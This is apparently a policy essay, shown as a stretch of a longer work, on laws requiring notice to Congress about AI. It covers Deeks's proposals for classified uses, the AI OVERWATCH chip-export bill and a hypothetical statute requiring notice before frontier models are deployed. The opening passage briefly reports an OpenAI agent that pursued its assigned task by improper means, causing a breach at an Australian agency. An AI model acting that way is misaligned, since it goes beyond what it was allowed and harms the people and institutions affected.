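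The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. Staff read it the next day but took until 15 September to alert the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, and until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

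*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. A legal deadline would have removed only part of that delay. About two thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its model had done, and a 72-hour deadline like the FRONTIER Act's starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Under such a deadline, the government would have heard in mid-August instead of September, still about two months after the break-in.

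It is also doubtful that the new laws would have covered the breach. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition but does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that an agent pursuing its assigned task by improper means was still under control. If OpenAI had reported the breach under that bill, the report would have gone confidentially to the US Commerce Department, and the bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

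## 2023 to 2026: proposals to give Congress notice of AI decisions

Two proposals would extend the older notification duties to AI. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wants Congress to oversee the government's riskiest uses of AI much as it oversees covert action. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would give Congress a review period before companies could sell advanced AI chips to China and a few other countries. Neither proposal would require notice to Congress before a company releases a frontier model to the public.

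### Deeks's double black box

Deeks worked as a lawyer at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. In *Who's Tackling Classified AI?* (Deeks, 2023), she pointed out that Congress and the White House were focusing on public uses of AI, although defence and intelligence agencies might be several steps ahead. The agencies had published principles such as reliability and accountability, but these were too general to settle hard questions like whether the CIA should use deepfakes to influence foreign elections.

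At that point, Deeks proposed that national security officials with clearances discuss secret uses of AI among themselves. They could use a tool like Pol.is, software that Taiwan's government had used to find points of agreement in a dispute over Uber's taxi service. She expected critics to object that the officials would be policing themselves, and answered that a diplomat, a CIA agent and a Justice Department lawyer see problems differently. But all three work for the president, so their discussions could not replace an outside check.

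Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) looks mainly to Congress for that check. The title refers to the secrecy around national security decisions and to the AI system itself, whose users, and often its programmers, cannot tell why it reached a particular recommendation.

Deeks's Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, which previewed the book, explained how secrecy and the opacity of AI compound each other. Secrecy makes it hard for overseers to find out whether an operation was legal, whether it was wise, and who was responsible if it went wrong. With AI, the officials who hold the secrets may not know the answers either. Investigators of the Iran-Contra affair could eventually question John Poindexter about his reasons. If he had relied on an opaque AI system's recommendation, even completely honest answers might not have explained the decision.

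Members of Congress may not know which incidents to investigate. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, recounts some of Deeks's examples. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether intelligence officers used AI to produce an important report. Government lawyers may struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it.

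Deeks also warns that autonomous American and foreign cyber tools could escalate a clash into armed conflict without anyone deciding to start one. Congress already receives notice of some military cyber operations within 48 hours after they occur, but an automated exchange could cause damage well before then.

### A covert action law for AI

Deeks proposes a framework statute that would restrict high-risk national security AI and require reports on it like those for covert action and risky cyber operations. The statute would also require notice to Congress of certain AI decisions, as the War Powers Resolution does when forces are sent into hostilities. It would ban AI from nuclear command and control.

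She also proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with permanent expert staff. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller complained that he could not consult staff or counsel about the NSA's surveillance programme. Such staff could have helped him, but only if officials had let them into the briefing.

Deeks draws on two older laws that differ in when Congress would get notice. A close copy of the covert action law would require the president to personally approve each high-risk use of AI, and would let members of Congress object in advance. Under a duty copied from the War Powers Resolution, Congress would usually learn of an AI decision after it had taken effect. If Congress cannot agree on a framework, Deeks wants it at least to require reports, based on existing models such as the 48-hour and six-month War Powers reports and the yearly reports on foreign intelligence surveillance.

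Much would depend on the definition of "high-risk". Deeks's examples include software that searches drone footage for possible targets, and cyber tools that act without a human decision. A broad definition would repeat the mistake of the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required findings even for minor operations. The definition could start from a presidential memorandum of October 2024, which required agencies to list each year their national security AI systems with a "high impact" on rights and safety.

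Patel agrees that reports to Congress would be better than the present situation, but doubts that the older models fit. Those models depend on "a discrete set of identifiable actions", whereas an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents it wants to hear about. Patel also asks what members would need to see, such as the training data, the system's outputs, case studies or simulations, and questions whether they and their staff could evaluate any of it.

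Deeks recognises that members may have little interest in overseeing AI, because both parties regard it as essential to competing with China. A notification law cannot change that, and members who want an agency to adopt AI faster are unlikely to use a notice to slow it down. Congress showed a similar preference in 2018, when it widened the military exemption for cyber operations because it thought officials were too cautious.

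### Notices about autonomous weapons

Congress already receives some notice about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A 2023 Defense Department directive required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It let the deputy secretary waive the review if there was an urgent military need.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 added yearly reports, through 2029, on the weapons the department has approved or deployed, including those that received waivers.

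These duties avoid the problem Patel raises about systems that run continuously, because a policy change, an approval and a waiver each have a date. But Congress would learn of decisions the department has already made. The duties also concern the weapons themselves, so they could miss software that recommends targets to a human who then orders the attack. And a notice about the policy may reveal little about practice. Patel points out that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate".

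Deeks's statute would cover much more of the government's own use of AI, but very little of what companies do. It would apply to a frontier model only when a national security agency put the model to a high-risk use. A company could release a model, or use one internally for months, without notifying Congress.

Classified notices would also leave members without outside help. Deeks wants the executive to explain publicly why and how it intends to use AI in national security. Patel doubts that agencies would volunteer much and suggests that Congress require unclassified summaries of the agencies' lists.

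### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The second proposal concerns the chips used to train and run AI models. For years the United States tried to keep its most advanced chips out of China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) recounts that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. A rule issued in January 2026 capped sales of each chip to China at half its sales in the United States. By Khawam's account, sales under the cap could still give China the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories were likely to make in 2026.

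Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025. He said Congress should oversee sales of AI chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025).

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers data centre chips and the computers that contain them. Its main threshold is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. Under export rules, this score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800.

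The bill also covers chips with lower scores if their performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is high enough. A score of 2,400 counts with a density of at least 1.6, and a score of 1,600 counts with a density of at least 3.2. A chip also qualifies, whatever its score, if it can exchange at least 1,400 gigabytes of data with its memory each second.

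Khawam thinks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fall below earlier export limits, probably does not meet the amended bill's processing tests but may meet its memory test. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described the original bill as covering anything at least as capable as the H20.

The first version named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also covered buyers elsewhere if their headquarters or ultimate parent company was in one of these countries, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by ordering chips through a foreign subsidiary.

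The Commerce Department would have to send a licence application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could then stop the export by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. The Senate could use the fast procedure from the arms sales law, while the House would give a resolution priority only after a committee had approved it.

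Under the bill, a resolution counts only if it is enacted within the 30 days, which leaves little time to override a veto. In 1986 the Senate's override vote on the Saudi missile sale came four weeks after the review period ended. On the same timetable, the Commerce Department could license the chips and the exporter could ship them while Congress was still trying to override the veto.

### Where the bill is stricter than arms sales law

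The bill closes two of the gaps that administrations have used to avoid notice of arms sales. It applies to exports of any value and forbids general licences for these chips, so a company could not escape review by splitting a large order into small ones. It also has no emergency waiver. Khawam defends leaving out a waiver for the most advanced chips because he sees no plausible emergency that would require the United States to send them to China, Russia or Iran.

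Congress would also receive far more information than it does about an arms sale. The Commerce Department would have to name the end user, specify the quantity and licence conditions, and supply the analysis behind its decision. It would also have to certify that the export had enforceable safeguards to prevent it from helping the buyer's armed forces or spies, and would not reduce America's lead in computing power.

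These certifications might stop more exports than the disapproval vote would. The original bill required officials to certify that there were enough chips and components to meet all American demand, which would be hard to do honestly during a shortage. A later version also required them to state that the government had no information linking the end user to military or surveillance work. The Defense Department has already listed Tencent, one of the most likely buyers, as a Chinese military company. But the bill sets up no independent check on the certifications, and an administration determined to sell could interpret the requirements loosely.

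Congress changed the bill several times in 2026, and the disapproval vote did not survive in every version:

| Version | Notice before a licence | Most advanced chips | Disapproval resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days | Same notice as other covered chips | Yes, with the Senate's fast procedure |
| House committee version, January 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in the summer recess | Banned | Yes |
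| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days, or 60 for notices sent from 10 July to 7 September | Banned | No provision |
| Mast's amendment to the House defence bill, June 2026 | Same as the Senate bill | Banned | Yes, without the Senate's fast procedure |

The ban, added in January, covers chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models. It also covers weaker chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 if they meet the ordinary processing thresholds, so that Nvidia cannot design another chip just below the limit. Mast and his colleagues evidently did not trust a review period to keep the best chips out of China.

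The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, with Democrats including Elizabeth Warren, kept the 30-day wait for other chips but did not provide for a disapproval resolution. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against a sale, but without the fast procedure the Senate's leaders could decline to schedule a vote, and opponents could filibuster. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered in June, has the same weakness.

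Mast's amendment gives Congress 60 days' notice in summer, but under its disapproval clause a resolution still counts only if it is enacted in the first 30 days. If a licence notice were sent in late July, most of those 30 days would pass while members were away. The Ford administration planned similar timing for the Jordan missile sale in 1975.

### The fight over the bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. A few days earlier, about a dozen conservative influencers had attacked it in very similar posts, two of which misspelled "AI" in the same way. The bill would give no member of Congress the power to approve a sale, but several posts warned that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has established who was behind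 the posts.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had a more serious objection. When a social media post called the bill an assault on presidential authority, he replied, "Correct." He also believed that selling chips to China would keep its AI companies dependent on American technology, and that strict controls would help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers win their business.

The constitutional objection is weak. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and the president controls exports mainly under powers that Congress has delegated. Congress can therefore attach conditions to those powers. The bill is also consistent with *Chadha* because it uses a joint resolution.

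The argument over selling advanced chips to China is harder to settle. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks China's shortage of chips is the main obstacle to its overtaking the United States in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", though his company competes with the Chinese firms that would buy the chips. Requiring notice would make officials defend each sale to Congress, though it would not resolve the dispute.

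FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for a hard line on China, also supported the bill, saying it would apply the arms sales review process that Congress had used since 1976. But Khawam argues that this process works mostly through its informal stage. The bill does not create one, and he doubts that Congress should write one into law, because informal review depends on both branches wanting it to work. An administration that opposes the bill might well send formal notices without warning and ignore any objections.

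Khawam would prefer notice without an emergency waiver to a statutory ban, even for the most advanced chips. A president who learns that Congress dislikes a sale can quietly withdraw it, but cannot adjust a ban when circumstances change. Although notice is more flexible, it would not by itself stop a president who refused to withdraw a sale.

### Into the defence bill

Sponsors then tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July Banks announced that the Senate's version included it. He said in a statement, published by WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the act would extend President Trump's own ban on exporting the most advanced chips for 18 months. The statement listed the certifications for less advanced chips but did not mention a disapproval vote. Presenting the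 bill as support for Trump's policy may have made it easier for Republicans to back. Chow (2026) reported China's objections the same week in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two rival companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip measures. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the measures would harm the American chip industry. Lobbying had worked in 2025 against the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill by Banks that would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones.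 The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House objected.

A scandal in November strengthened the sponsors' position. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said there was "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Members had worried about these exports for a year, but the scandal made the issue urgent, which fits McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm" model of oversight.

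Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his approval was the last the sponsors needed to add the measures to the defence bill. It described an 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips and a 30-day window in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so the procedure for blocking a licence was still uncertain.

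Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would find the defence bill hard to veto because he wants its money for the armed forces and the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

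Even if the act passes, Congress will receive notice only when somebody applies for a licence. It will receive none when chips are smuggled, and Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The earlier versions would also have let approved American cloud companies send chips to most other countries without the usual licences, if the companies kept ownership and control. Chinese firms can rent computing power in overseas data centres, a loophole that the December version reportedly addresses.

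The act also does not cover models trained on these chips. An American company could publish the weights of a frontier model for anyone in China to download, and the act would not require anyone to tell Congress.

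## How a law requiring notice of AI deployments would work in practice

One way to see how a law requiring companies to notify Congress of new frontier models would work is to draft one on the pattern of arms sales law and look for the places where it fails. The following statute is hypothetical:

1. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must notify four committees at least 30 days before deploying it. They are the intelligence committees of both chambers, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.
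2. The notice must describe what the model can do, how the company tested it, what safeguards it has and who will be able to use it.
3. The president can waive the 30-day wait by declaring an emergency that requires immediate deployment.
4. Congress can forbid the deployment by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, using the Senate's fast procedure for arms sales.

### Which models would require notice

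The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 order, and California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all use it. By December 2026, it no longer identified the most capable models. That month Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's data on how it trained its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The hypothetical statute would not have covered any of the models below the threshold.

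The threshold might have covered a few other models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have exceeded it. Outsiders cannot check, because AI companies normally keep these numbers from their competitors.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to remarks by Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But after a tenfold cut from 10²⁶, models with the same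 abilities would fall below the new threshold in only about 15 months. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review its threshold every two years, but only to decide whether to raise it.

A lower threshold has a drawback too. David Sacks, who had opposed the chip bill, complained in October that the threshold of 10²⁵ in a draft bill Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers would eventually cover startups far from the frontier (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Anthropic's published *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would exempt most startups by covering only companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

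Revenue and spending are easy to audit, but they describe the company rather than the model, and a rich company releases many harmless models. It makes sense to count spending as well as revenue because a well-funded newcomer with no sales could build a dangerous model.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models within years or months. Results also depend on when the company runs the test. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. After further training they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability,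 Radar Digital reported. A test at the end of pretraining would have missed the difference, but a test after all training is finished leaves little time for a 30-day wait before deployment.

The most workable trigger probably combines these measures. Spending and revenue would determine which companies have to comply, and a comparison with each company's earlier models would determine which deployments need notice. Anthropic proposes such a comparison for system cards, the public reports that companies issue with new models. A company would have to publish a system card when a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than any it has deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The company would make that judgement itself, so an outside evaluator would need to check it. A computing threshold could remain as an additional trigger,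 because a company can calculate how much computing a model will need before training starts.

### When deployment begins

Companies rarely give a new model to everyone at once. They may start with a few testers, then add selected customers, then the paying public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

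If the 30-day notice period had to end before the first outside customer used the model, Congress would learn about the model early, but the company might not have finished its safety tests. If the period had to end only before general release, many businesses might already depend on the model by then. The exception for evaluation creates a loophole, because a company could invite thousands of people to "evaluate" a model that they use for ordinary work. Limiting the number of testers would mostly close this loophole.

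Companies also keep changing their models after release. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further, calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Notifying Congress of every change would overwhelm the committees with paperwork, as the Hughes-Ryan Amendment risked doing by covering minor covert operations. Arms sales law has a better rule for upgrades, which need a new notice only if they make the equipment more capable or sensitive than the original notice described.

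If the statute defined "deploying" as giving a model to outsiders, it would not cover internal deployment. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The public learned of the November model because Kaplan chose to publish a chart, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

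Requiring 30 days' notice before employees could use a new model would delay ordinary research, including research on whether the model is safe. It would be more practical to require notice within 48 hours after the model is first used outside the team that built and tested it. Congress would learn of the model too late to prevent that first use, but months earlier than it would from a release notice.

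Publishing a model's weights is the only kind of deployment that nobody can reverse. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models within about a day of the government's order, so a law against a model that runs on its developer's own computers could still do some good weeks after release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a law against it would do almost no good. Congress therefore most needs the waiting period for open models, and it could sensibly set a longer one for them. But a foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts could still publish weights without notifying anyone.

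### Thirty days and the congressional calendar

Congress has needed much more than 30 days to finish a fight with a president over an arms sale. The Saudi missile sale of 1986 and the emergency sales of 2019 ran as follows, counted in days from the notice:

| Step | 1986 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate votes to disapprove | Day 28 | Day 27 |
| House votes to disapprove | Day 29 | Day 54 |
| President vetoes | Day 43 | Day 61 |
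| Senate fails to override | Day 58 | Day 66 |

Under the hypothetical statute, the company could deploy its model on day 30. The Senate's failed votes to override vetoes on arms sales in 1986 and 2019 came four or five weeks after day 30, so even a successful vote on the same schedule would be too late to prevent deployment.

Congress has dealt with this problem once before, in the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015. That law stopped President Obama from lifting sanctions during a 30-day review period. If Congress passed a resolution against the nuclear deal, he had to wait up to 12 more days while he considered it, and another ten after any veto. Similar extensions would suit the AI statute. Ten days would not have been enough in 1986, when the Senate tried to override Reagan 15 days after his veto, though it might have voted sooner if it had faced a deadline.

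Congress may find it easier to block an AI deployment than an arms sale, because the president is not committed to a private company's model as he is to a sale he has proposed. He might even welcome a resolution blocking the model. In June 2026, for example, the administration was more willing than Congress to restrict a model. If the president signed the resolution, simple majorities would be enough. But a president who dislikes a model may have quicker ways to stop it, so the resolution would matter most when he supports the company, and Congress would then need two thirds of each house to override his veto.

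AI companies now release new models about as fast as Congress can complete this process. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. A company's next notice could arrive while Congress was still debating the previous one. If five companies each released a model every ten weeks, the committees would receive 26 notices a year and have about two under review at any time.

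The wait would also be expensive for companies, because a model may be its maker's best for only two or three months, and thirty days is a large part of that. A company could shorten the delay by sending its notice while it finished testing, but the committees would then be reading preliminary results. The statute could allow this if it required the company to send the final results at least ten days before release.

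An emergency waiver is easier to justify for AI deployments than for chip sales to China. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use, and criminals will soon have a similar one. Making defenders wait 30 days for the model could do real harm. But a president could also call competition with China an emergency and waive the wait for almost any model. Companies would lobby for waivers because they could then deploy their models 30 days sooner.

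A narrower waiver would cover the first case without allowing the second. It could let a company give the model to named defenders at once while everyone else waited the full 30 days, and it could exclude publishing the weights. The arms sales waiver has neither kind of limit.

### Trade secrets and classified information

Most of what a company would want to keep confidential in its notice would be trade secrets rather than classified information. The company decides what to treat as a trade secret and can show it to anyone who promises confidentiality, whereas executive officials decide what to classify and only people with a security clearance can read it. Committees could therefore ask outside engineers to read a commercial notice. Senator Rockefeller could not ask outside engineers about the surveillance programme because what he had learned was classified.

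Companies will still resist disclosure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since a careless rival might use the same methods, but readers had to take METR's main conclusions largely on trust.

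METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had cut material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for public reports. A developer can remove trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, justify the removal and send the full version to the Commerce Department. The hypothetical statute could adopt the same rule and require that the committees also get the full version.

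A two-part notice would suit this arrangement. The public part would give the company's name, the earliest release date, the main dangers it tested for and the results in general terms. The confidential part would contain the technical details. If the government had helped to test the model for hacking or weapons skills, the notice might need a third, classified part. Even the public part would be valuable to rivals and investors, because it would announce a product a month ahead. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress and their staff may not trade on what they learn in their work, but a company might reasonably doubt how well that law works.

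Publishing part of the notice would also let outsiders alert legislators to problems, which they can't do when the whole notice is secret. Independent researchers could ask why a company had left out an obvious test, and customers or rival companies could report problems they had seen in earlier versions of the system.

A member who read something alarming in the confidential part could reveal it during legislative business, because the Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later agreed that he could not be prosecuted for it. Members rarely go this far, partly because their own chamber can punish them and officials may stop confiding in them.

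Employees may know more than a notice contains, but the law protects whistleblowers unevenly. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI criticised the whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, for protecting only employees who reported a violation of federal law. An engineer who reported that a legal release was dangerous would have had no protection. Bullock preferred a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would also cover reports to government of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. A notification statute needs that broader rule because the releases it gives Congress a chance to stop will usually be legal.

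### What changes when a company is the deployer

The president can sell weapons abroad only because Congress has given him the power, so Congress can attach a waiting period to it. A company needs no such permission to release software, so the hypothetical statute would have to forbid the release first and then allow it after 30 days.

American law already requires companies to give notice before large mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, they must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and normally wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the wait continues until after the companies have supplied it. A similar rule would be useful in an AI statute, because a company that gave too little detail would only delay its own deployment. But merger notices go to agencies that must persuade a court before they can block a deal, whereas Congress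 would be giving itself much more discretion.

A company could object on free speech grounds both to writing the notice and to waiting to deploy its model. Courts often allow laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of laws that make businesses give opinions on disputed subjects. Requiring test results would therefore be legally safer than requiring a company to explain how its model might harm society.

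The wait raises a harder constitutional question, because American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone speaks. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make a mathematician obtain a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but officials loosened the rules before it decided. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Nobody knows how far these cases extend to model weights, which people cannot read as they read code. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not ready to treat even a chatbot's answers as speech.

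The government would have a fair chance of defending a short waiting period in court if it applied to every powerful model, regardless of the views in its output. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, largely because Congress had acted to protect national security and not to suppress particular views.

A resolution of disapproval would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Congress does not have to give a reason for opposing an arms sale, and under the hypothetical statute it would not have to give one for blocking a model. If members had complained in debate about a chatbot's politics, the company would quote them in court. The statute would be easier to defend if each resolution had to identify a specific danger and lapsed when the company fixed it.

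The Constitution forbids Congress to pass bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. A resolution against one company's model would name its target without a trial, so a court would have to decide whether the resolution was a punishment. Blocking a sale to a foreign government rarely raises this problem.

Congress has usually won when a law is challenged as a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The Supreme Court let it take control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers in 1977, although the law named only him, because Congress had a legitimate reason to preserve them. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's software in government computers, treating it as a precaution rather than a punishment. The same court rejected TikTok's attainder claim in 2024.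 A resolution that blocked one AI model until its maker corrected a stated fault would probably survive too, but one that barred a company from all future releases might not.

The joint resolution would satisfy *Chadha* because the president could veto it. But Justice Powell wrote separately in that case that Congress should not act as a court and judge individuals, and his concern applies more to an American company than to an arms sale.

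A notice requirement is easier to enforce against a company than against a president. Courts can fine a company or order it to stop, while Congress had no reliable way to make President Trump obey its resolution on Iran. But the Justice Department would normally bring the case, and an administration that favoured the company might not bring it.

The FRONTIER Act partly solves this for its own reporting rules by also letting state attorneys general sue if they have signed up to receive the reports, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. The maximum penalty is $1 million a day for each violation, so a company that released a model 30 days early might pay $30 million. A developer with billions in revenue could find that worth paying for a month's lead. Anthropic suggests penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would deter the largest developers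 better. A court order to withdraw the model would deter them more, except where the company had published the weights.

### Who in Congress could judge a notice

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technology for its committees. The office had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million a year when a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again. But the office's major studies often took well over a year, so it would have been poorly suited to a 30-day review.

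Two other agencies now do part of its work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, formed a science and technology team in 2019 that assesses new technology and examines how agencies use AI. The Congressional Research Service explains policy and law and answers members' questions in confidence. Both can help a committee understand a notice in general terms, but neither has the job of testing an unreleased model, which the committee would need if it doubted the company's results.

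Few congressional staff have the technical expertise to assess a notice. The House caps staff pay at a little over $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies offer experienced researchers. Staff cleared to read intelligence material mostly work for a handful of committees and tend to know more about spying or defence than about machine learning. A new recruit may wait months for a clearance. If trade secrets were kept separate from classified material, a committee could hire an engineer to start on most of a notice without waiting for a clearance.

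Bullock similarly argues that the executive branch cannot build technical expertise in days or even months, so it should start before it needs to act. Congress has even more reason to start early because it has less to build on. The draft Bullock was reviewing would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, but that would help Congress only if the center shared its findings.

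A new committee is one possible start. On 19 November 2026, during the contest for Senate majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He asked them to consider a select committee on AI that would work alongside the existing committees and have "the power and resources to help the Senate keep pace" with the technology (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan committee of this kind in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026).

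The committee would be a natural place to send notice of new models, although Hickenlooper did not propose this. Its members could build up knowledge from one notice to the next, and its staff could include engineers from the start. The Senate can create such a committee without the House or the president, but the House would need its own if both chambers were to judge notices well.

Hickenlooper presented the proposed committee partly as a way to make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI. Companies would be slow to confide in a committee they saw as a campaign platform, and Republicans would have little reason to keep it if they regained the Senate. The Senate reduced similar suspicions about its intelligence committee in 1976 by giving the majority party only one more seat than the minority, and it could do the same here.

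### How a company or president could avoid the statute

The methods that presidents have used to avoid notice of covert action and arms sales mostly have counterparts for AI:

| Method | Earlier example | How it could work under the hypothetical statute |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below the threshold | Oliver North's plan to split missile purchases | Train a model just under 10²⁶ operations, or use several smaller models together |
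| Declare an emergency | Arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2019 | Obtain a presidential waiver by citing competition with China |
| Use a different legal label | "Operational preparation of the environment" | Call a wide release an evaluation, or supply the model through a secret government contract |
| Tell very few people | The surveillance briefings after 2001 | Brief only the committee chairs and cite trade secrets |
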